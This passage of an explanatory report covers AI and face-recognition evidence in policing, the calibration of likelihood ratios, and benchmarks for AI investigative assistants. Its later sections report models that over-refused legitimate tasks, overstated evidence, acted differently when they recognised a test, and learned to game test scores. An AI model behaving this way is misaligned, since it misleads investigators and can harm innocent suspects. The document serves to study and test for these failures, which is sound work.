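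Rule 707 would do little for someone like Osorio, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant, and prosecutors dropped his case before trial. The rule also would not have applied to Cybercheck's reports in Ohio, because those were state cases and the company's founder testified about the system himself.

A rule that depends on a machine's reliability also works only if the defence knows that police used the machine. *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* (The Indiana Lawyer, 2026) reports that judges have not settled when prosecutors must disclose that use. Disclosure can change a judge's decision. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause for a drink-driving arrest after learning that the officer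 had written the report with an AI tool. That case involved no match, but a judge could respond the same way if police used an AI assistant to write up a search result.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates what police do with a match before any trial. Police who use face recognition on recorded images may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Two competent people must also separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police from this second rule. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

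The word "solely" leaves the same gap that American "lead only" policies do, and two people reviewing the same photographs can make the same mistake. Detroit's rule is stronger because it requires evidence from outside the face search.

### What corroboration rules cost

Police have a serious objection to rules under which a match alone cannot establish probable cause. The evidence that would confirm a match may be in the suspect's home or on his phone, and police generally cannot search either without probable cause. If they have no other evidence to establish it, a guilty person may go free.

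How much this matters depends on how reliable the matches are. Suppose police have 1,000 leads and can find independent evidence against 80% of the culprits and 2% of the innocent people among them. The table compares arresting everyone with arresting only those with independent evidence against them.

| | Each lead has a 4% chance of being right | Each lead has a 95% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
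| Culprits among the leads | 40 | 950 |
| Innocent people among the leads | 960 | 50 |
| Culprits not arrested because of the rule | 8 | 190 |
| Innocent people not arrested because of the rule | 941 | 49 |

The rule spares more than 100 innocent people for every culprit it protects when leads are weak, but when leads are strong it protects about four culprits for every innocent person it spares, which many people would think is too many. A better rule might require less corroboration when police can prove, with test results for similar images, that a match is very reliable. Until police routinely have those results, Detroit's blanket rule is safer, because an officer who overrates a match would also be too ready to exempt it.

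The table probably overstates the harm, since police may find evidence against some of the 190 culprits later. It also leaves out one harm of wrongful arrests, that detectives may stop looking for the real culprit while they have the wrong person in custody.

We have very little evidence on how many crimes these rules leave unsolved. New York police got 2,510 possible matches from face recognition in 2019, but that figure doesn't show how many they could have corroborated. Researchers could measure how the share of violent crimes solved in Detroit changed after its new rules, and compare that with the change in similar cities. They would have to separate the effect of the corroboration rule from the effects of the other changes in the settlement.

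AI tools may also reduce the time detectives spend checking matches. The maker of Longeye, an AI tool for detectives, told The Indiana Lawyer that in 2026 it had compressed about 34 years' worth of detective work into a few months, across 35 agencies. This is the company's own estimate of time saved, and it doesn't measure how many crimes were solved. But if a detective works 1,800 hours a year, even a tenth of those 34 years would be enough for about 3,000 of the two-hour checks in the earlier example.

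## Testing whether the reports are calibrated

A report that gives a match a likelihood ratio of 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone noticing, because a single case rarely shows how strong its evidence was. Checking the figure takes many comparisons in which the tester knows whether the person left the trace. A comparison with the person who left it is a true match, and a comparison with anyone else is a false match. A calibrated system gives a ratio of 10 ten times as often to true matches as to false ones, for example to 300 of 1,000 true matches and 30 of 1,000 false ones. If it gave that ratio to 150 of the false matches, the evidence would be worth only 2, and the system would be overstating it fivefold.

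Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to tell true matches from false ones. A system that answers 1 every time is perfectly calibrated and completely useless. A system that gives every true match a 3 and every false match a 2 separates them perfectly, but its numbers are badly wrong, because a ratio of 2 counts against a person and here only innocent people get it. (The vocabulary varies. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance* uses "calibration" for the process of adjusting a system and "consistency" for the quality described here.)

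### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

One widely used score, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, measures both qualities at once:

cost = ½ × [mean of log2(1 + 1/LR) over true matches + mean of log2(1 + LR) over false matches]

A true match costs more the lower its ratio, and a false match costs more the higher its ratio. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always answers 1 scores exactly 1, because log2(2) is 1. Here is the calculation for four comparisons:

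| Comparison | Ratio given | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True match | 100 | 0.014 |
| True match | 10 | 0.138 |
| False match | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| False match | 10 | 3.459 |

The means are 0.076 for the true matches and 1.737 for the false ones, so the cost is 0.91. If the last ratio had been 0.1 instead of 10, the cost would have been 0.08. One misleading ratio of 10 therefore removes most of the system's value, even though the other three ratios were good. A misleading ratio of 100 would have raised the cost to 1.71, which is worse than if the system had always reported a ratio of 1.

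A good value for the log likelihood ratio cost is hard to specify. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, 80 of which reported the cost. The best value on each data set ranged from 0.12 to 1.662 for face comparison and from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition. So on at least one set of faces, even the best system did worse than a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1. The reviewers warn that the values may depend more on the test data than on the method, and want developers to use shared public data sets.

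### Tippett plots and recalibration

The log-likelihood-ratio cost is an average, so it can hide where a system goes wrong. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) uses it alongside a Tippett plot, which shows the whole range of likelihood ratios. The plot has one curve for true matches and one for false matches, each showing the share of comparisons that reached at least a given ratio.

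The two curves allow a quick check for overstatement. If a system is calibrated, ratios of 100 or more must turn up at least 100 times as often for true matches as for false ones. Suppose 60% of true matches and 2% of false matches reach 100. The first share is only 30 times the second, so the system overstates its high ratios.

Developers can often correct this by recalibrating the system, which means replacing its stated ratios with the ones that the test data support. A common method is the pool adjacent violators algorithm:

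1. Sort the comparisons by stated ratio, and put equal ratios in one group.
2. For each group, divide the share of all true matches that fall in it by the share of all false matches that do.
3. Wherever a group has a lower result than the group below it, merge the two and calculate again.
4. When the results no longer fall as the stated ratios rise, use them as the new ratios.

In the four comparisons above, one true match and one false match got a 10, so the 10 becomes 1. Only a false match got 0.01, which becomes 0, and only a true match got 100, which becomes infinite. The cost falls from 0.91 to 0.50. Van Lierop and colleagues explain that the remaining cost measures poor discrimination, and the amount removed (0.41 here) measures poor calibration. The split does not show whether the system overstated or understated the evidence, or by how much, which is another reason to look at the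 plot.

The infinite ratio also shows the danger of the method, because one comparison is not enough to conclude that a stated ratio of 100 proves identity. Developers need to recalibrate on one set of comparisons and test the result on another.

Other measures assess calibration alone. *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (2021) compares four of them, including a new one called devPAV that did at least as well as the existing measures. The comparison used simulated ratios, so it doesn't show how the measures behave on ratios from casework.

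### What 3,000 comparisons can support

Suppose a developer tests a system on 3,000 comparisons with innocent people, none of which gets a high ratio, and reports a ratio of a million for a match. If innocent people matched 1 time in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 comparisons. So the test rules out ratios much below 1,000 but can't distinguish 1,000 from a million. Supporting a million in the same way would take about 3 million such comparisons without an error.

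*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) gets a similar limit from a simple model. Two samples share a trait that a person either has or lacks, and a database shows how common the trait is. The likelihood ratio for the shared trait can never exceed the number of people in the database plus one. With 3,000 people the maximum is 3,001, reached only if none of them has the trait. If two have it, the ratio falls to about 1,000.

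The log-likelihood-ratio cost gives almost no protection against this kind of exaggeration. If a system raises its ratio for every true match from 1,000 to 1,000,000, its cost falls by 0.0007. The exaggeration slightly improves the score unless the test includes a false match that also gets a ratio of 1,000,000.

Comparing every photograph in a collection with every other one produces far more pairs, but they are not independent. With 15,000 photographs, each appears in 14,999 pairs, so one man with a very ordinary face can cause many of the errors. DNA analysts reach ratios in the billions by multiplying figures for separate markers, which assumes that the markers are independent. Researchers have to check that assumption separately. None of the DNA publications in the review by van Lierop and colleagues reported the log-likelihood-ratio cost, possibly because with good samples it would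 be too close to zero to reveal much.

### A good average that fails at low prior odds

*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) reports a validation of a neural network on glass evidence. The researchers trained the best version of their model 21 times and chose the run with the median performance on separate validation data. On test data, that run had an error score of 0.0225. Poor calibration accounted for 0.007 of that, or about 30%, compared with about 70% for the best earlier model trained on similar data.

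These are excellent results, but the cost assumes that true and false matches are equally likely beforehand. An empirical cross-entropy plot repeats the calculation for other prior odds. On that plot, the glass system did better than one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, except at log prior odds of −3 or below. On the usual base-10 scale, that means prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower, and a database search for a suspect often starts from much lower odds.

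For example, suppose a system gives every true match a likelihood ratio of 100,000 and nearly every false match a ratio of 1/100,000, but gives 1 false match in 1,000 a ratio of 100,000 too. Its log-likelihood-ratio cost is only 0.008. If it is used to search 10,001 people, one of whom is the culprit, the culprit and about 10 innocent people will get 100,000. Bayes' rule then gives each of them a 91% probability of being the culprit, but the correct figure is 1 in 11, or 9%. Under the same kind of logarithmic penalty, someone who took these ratios at face value would score worse than someone who ignored the system.

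*Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) makes too broad a claim when it says that any system with a cost below 1 will improve decisions. Such a system may improve them when the prior odds are about even, as when police already have a suspect. Developers should test a system at the prior odds of a large database search before using it for one.

The test data must also resemble the case, as with the face comparisons described earlier. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) makes the same point about written texts. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* uses the log-likelihood-ratio cost to compare combinations of facial attributes and image quality, partly because there were too many to plot separately.

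### Scoring posterior probabilities

When a report gives the probability that someone is the culprit, the tester needs a different score. Counting right and wrong answers is not enough, because a system that says 51% and one that says 100% are equally "correct" when the man is guilty. Two better scores are:

- The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person is the culprit and 0 if not.
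- The logarithmic score, which is the average of −log2(q), where q is the probability that the report gave to what turned out to be true.

Lower scores are better on both measures, and both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average only by stating the true probability. The log-likelihood-ratio cost belongs to the same family. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes it as the logarithmic score of the probabilities obtained from even prior odds.

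Suppose face searches return 25 candidates, of whom one is the culprit, and a system gives all of them the same probability:

| Probability given to each candidate | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.038 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.040 | infinite |
| 93% | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Both scores penalize the 93% heavily, but the Brier score barely separates the correct 4% from an answer of 0% for everyone on the lists. Most people in a large search are innocent, so the logarithmic score is the better choice there. However, a single wrong answer of 0% makes the total logarithmic score infinite, so a tester should also report how often such answers occur.

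A tester can check calibration directly by collecting all the people to whom a system gave about a 5% chance of being the culprit and counting how many were. This needs many cases. If the system is calibrated, we would expect 10 culprits among 200 such people, but anything from about 5 to 16 would be unsurprising.

### Sixteen models in a simulated city

Testing an AI assistant requires case files with known answers, which real files rarely have. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) gets around this by simulating the roughly 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania. The program first generates what everyone does in a day, then derives phone, bank, court and licence-plate records from it. The researchers stage crimes in the simulated city and let language models query the records. Some crimes leave too little evidence to identify anyone, and the researchers don't tell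 the models which ones.

Sixteen models each made one attempt at five tasks that asked who had committed a shooting, a bombing or an abduction. No model found a culprit. The models named only wrong people in 53 of the 80 attempts and declined to answer in 26, and one run ended without an answer. Semenov and Dorofeev looked closely at two of the Claude models and found that they had ranked suspects by gun ownership, criminal record and movement after the crime, without linking them to the crime. In the school shooting, these criteria favoured armed adults who left the area, but the culprit was a student who had died at the scene.

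A model can also decline too often. GPT-6 Luna declined 22 of the benchmark's 32 tasks and averaged only 0.47 out of 1 on the ten it answered. GPT-6 Sol declined 13 and averaged 0.93 on the other 19. A good test set therefore needs plenty of cases that the evidence settles.

The scoring discourages reports that police need. A correct full identification earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0, so naming someone raises the expected score only if he is more than 50% likely to be the culprit. A model that gives its top suspect a 40% probability would score better on average by declining to name him, although a detective would want that lead. A calibration test should instead require the likelihood ratio and the probability, and score them with the formulas above.

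### Altering one case file

A tester can learn more by changing one thing at a time in the same file. Suppose a camera films a thief, and 640,000 people could have committed the theft. Police search a gallery of 40,000 of them. The software is certain to match the thief if he is in the gallery, and it matches 1 innocent person in 100,000. Exactly one man matches. On average, 6 of the 600,000 people outside the gallery would also match, so the chance that the matched man is the thief is 1 in 7, or about 14%.

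| Change to the file | Correct response |
|---|---|
| None | Likelihood ratio of 100,000, probability of 14% |
| The unsearched part of the pool shrinks to 100,000 people | Same ratio, 50% |
| The unsearched part grows to 9.9 million | Same ratio, 1% |
| The file no longer gives the size of the pool | Same ratio, no probability, and a request for the pool |
| Another detective suspects the man because of the match | Still 14% |
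| The user suspects him because of the match | Still 14% |
| The user adds an independent clue with a ratio of 20 | 77% |
| A witness picks him from a lineup after the search | 31%, using a ratio of 2.7 |

When the size of the pool isn't given, a very good answer would add that the match is more likely right than wrong only if the search left out fewer than 100,000 possible culprits.

The two rows about a suspicion follow Atwell and colleagues' method for distinguishing sycophancy from a reaction that anyone's opinion would produce. The row about the clue is meant to identify an assistant that resists pressure by ignoring everything the user says.

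For the last row, the file must include test results for witnesses who see a look-alike chosen by software. The 2.7 comes from the lineup experiment with the largest gallery. An assistant that instead used 8.5, the figure for a suspect found in some other way, would answer 59% because it would count the resemblance twice.

The files must also contain guilty and innocent men in the right proportion. If the tester made the matched man guilty in half of them, the correct answer of 14% would look far too low. A simulation avoids this by choosing each thief at random from the whole pool. Out of 10,000 simulated thefts, about 2,900 would produce exactly one match. The matched man would be the thief in about 420 of those, and in the rest the thief would not be in the gallery.

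### When the gallery should change the answer

The ratio stays the same when the pool changes because the software applied a fixed threshold. The weight of a first-ranked face does depend on the size of the gallery, so an assistant that ignored the gallery's size would be wrong.

Suppose 100,000 people could have committed a crime, and the report states only that a man ranked first. If the gallery holds 1,000 of them, it has a 1% chance of including the culprit. If the software would rank the culprit first 80% of the time when he is in the gallery, the first-ranked man has a 0.8% chance of being the culprit, and ranking first has a likelihood ratio of about 800. If the gallery holds 50,000 of them, the software might rank the culprit first only 70% of the time, because more people could outrank him. But he now has a 50% chance of being in the gallery, so the first-ranked man has a 35% chance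 of being the culprit, and the likelihood ratio is about 54,000.

A larger gallery does not always help. If police added 10 million people from other states who could not have done it, the culprit would be no more likely to be in the gallery, and more look-alikes could outrank him. If he then ranked first only 40% of the time when he was in the gallery, 20% of first-ranked faces would be the culprit's, before anyone checked where the person lived. The test should include enlargements that make the culprit more likely to be in the gallery and enlargements that don't, and the assistant should ask who the additional people are.

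### Reports that share a source

Dependent evidence needs more than one test file, because dependence comes in degrees. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test with an exact answer for each degree. Two sources each pass on three reports about a yes-or-no question, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. At a dependence of 0, the three reports from a source make their errors independently. At 1, they are copies. Their figures for how much three agreeing reports add can be turned into likelihood ratios:

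| Dependence | Number of independent reports the three are worth | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

As a possible fix, Shao and colleagues told four models to count each source once, and found that this could help or harm. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers had been almost exactly right without it, and following it moved them about 21 percentage points away from the right answer in a typical case. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

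An assistant that always followed this instruction would pass a test in which every repeated report was a copy. The test should also include partly independent reports, which belong somewhere in the middle of the table, such as those from three neighbours who each saw a man run past and then compared notes. Testers should score how far each answer is from the correct one, because an assistant can follow the instruction and still be far off.

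### Do readers decide better?

A calibrated report is of little use if detectives make the same arrests with it as without it. A randomised trial would test this, using working detectives and case files for which the researchers know whether the suspect is the culprit. One group would see "93% match", and the other would see the full report on the same search. Each detective would write down the probability that the suspect is the culprit and choose the next step, such as checking his address, questioning him or applying for an arrest warrant.

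Researchers should include strong matches as well as weak ones, because a report that discouraged detectives from acting on any match would prevent wrongful arrests but also let culprits go. They can choose a probability above which an arrest is justified, such as the 75% in the earlier example, and count as mistakes both arrests below that level and failures to act above it.

Such a trial would need about 150 detectives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if, on a weak match, 40% of those who saw only the score applied for a warrant and 25% of those who saw the full report did.

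A second trial could check whether readers use the test results in a report. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, compare two experts who make the same statement, one with no errors in many realistic tests and the other with several errors in few tests. The first expert's statement deserves more weight. They object to calling a method simply "validated", because that word leaves out the number of tests, the conditions and the results. Researchers could give two groups of detectives the same likelihood ratio with different test records, and see whether the group shown the worse record trusts the ratio less.

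The trial should use the assistant's own prose. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points out that there is no agreed right answer for what makes a good summary. The probability a reader takes from a summary, however, can be checked against a correct value. If an assistant calculates 14% and detectives who read its explanation answer 60% on average, the explanation has failed even if every sentence in it is true.

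### Known answers hidden in real casework

People may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that most proficiency tests for forensic analysts are open, differ from ordinary casework in their packaging and paperwork, and have been criticised as too easy. All of this may inflate measured accuracy. Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Semenov and Dorofeev removed signs of one from their files.

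Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center create samples with known answers and submit them as ordinary cases, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. The programme covers six sections of the laboratory, including firearms, fingerprints and digital evidence, and tests the whole process from the arrival of the evidence onwards.

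A police department could do the same with face searches. It could film volunteers with a shop camera, put photos of some of them in the gallery and leave the others out, and send the footage to its analysts as a routine request. This would show how often the analysts name someone when the right person is missing. Someone would have to stop each test before a detective acted on it, because the software would return real, innocent people.

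### Logging every search

Planted cases can measure the analysts' accuracy, but only real searches show how often the people they find are culprits. To measure this, a department has to log every search when it happens, including the threshold, all the candidates, the stated likelihood ratio and the pool. It then has to record the outcome of each lead, including the ones that detectives dropped.

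Leaving dropped leads out of an audit can badly distort the results. Suppose analysts give 1,000 leads a 10% chance each, and 100 of them are right. Detectives pursue the 200 that look best, which include 80 of the correct ones, and drop the other 800. Auditors who checked only the pursued leads would find that 40% were right and conclude that the analysts had been too cautious, even though 10% was correct for the full set. To avoid this, the auditors could also take a random sample of dropped leads and check them using records that can be searched without harming the person, such as prison and work records.

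### Cases that nobody solves

Many leads will never be confirmed or ruled out. Suppose an audit of 1,000 leads finds that 300 were right and 200 were wrong, but cannot resolve the other 500. The share of all leads that were right could be anywhere from 30%, if every unresolved lead was wrong, to 80%, if every one was right. The audit should publish that range, because the 60% rate among resolved leads holds for all 1,000 only if the unresolved leads were right at the same rate.

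The match can also influence the outcome that is supposed to check it. An innocent man may plead guilty because he expects a jury to believe the software. If auditors count such pleas as confirmation, they will record the software's mistakes as successes. They should accept only evidence that would probably have come out differently if the match had been wrong. The money in signed bands that police found in the *Chatrie* case meets that standard, but a lineup choice based on the same resemblance does not. The people who judge the outcomes should ideally not know the original likelihood ratio.

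Official investigations can supply some cases where the right answer is that nobody knows. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents a test built from 731 cases, mainly accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. In each case, a model requests evidence and then closes the case or leaves it open. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right cause in 84% of the test cases but overstated the evidence in 91% of its answers. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

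### Systems that learn the test

The same study shows how easily a system can score well without using the evidence. Some agencies in the data usually find a cause and others usually don't. A rule based only on which agency the case came from scored 83.0 on a scale where guessing gives 50, while Gemini scored 79.3. A police test would have the same flaw if most of its DNA suspects were guilty and most of its face recognition suspects innocent, because an assistant could do well just by checking which kind of search the file described.

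An assistant that asks for more information when the pool is removed from a police file may be reacting only to a shorter file. A tester should therefore prepare a control file that has lost an irrelevant detail instead, such as the make of the camera, and check whether the assistant asks for more information there too. Bi and colleagues used this kind of control. They removed the evidence on which a conclusion rests and compared the result with a file that had lost the same number of other items. Removing the key evidence made Gemini only 7 percentage points less likely to close a case than removing other evidence did. The difference was 26 points for a small model they had trained on worked investigations.

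Training a model on the test's own score can make its decisions depend less on the evidence. This happened when Bi and colleagues rewarded their model only for closing the right cases, even though its score rose from 69.2 to 83.3. Test files can also leak into later models' training data, a risk that *Responsible AI in criminal justice* raises too. Police should therefore keep their test files private and generate new ones for each round, with different pools and error rates, so that an assistant can't pass by repeating a number it has seen.
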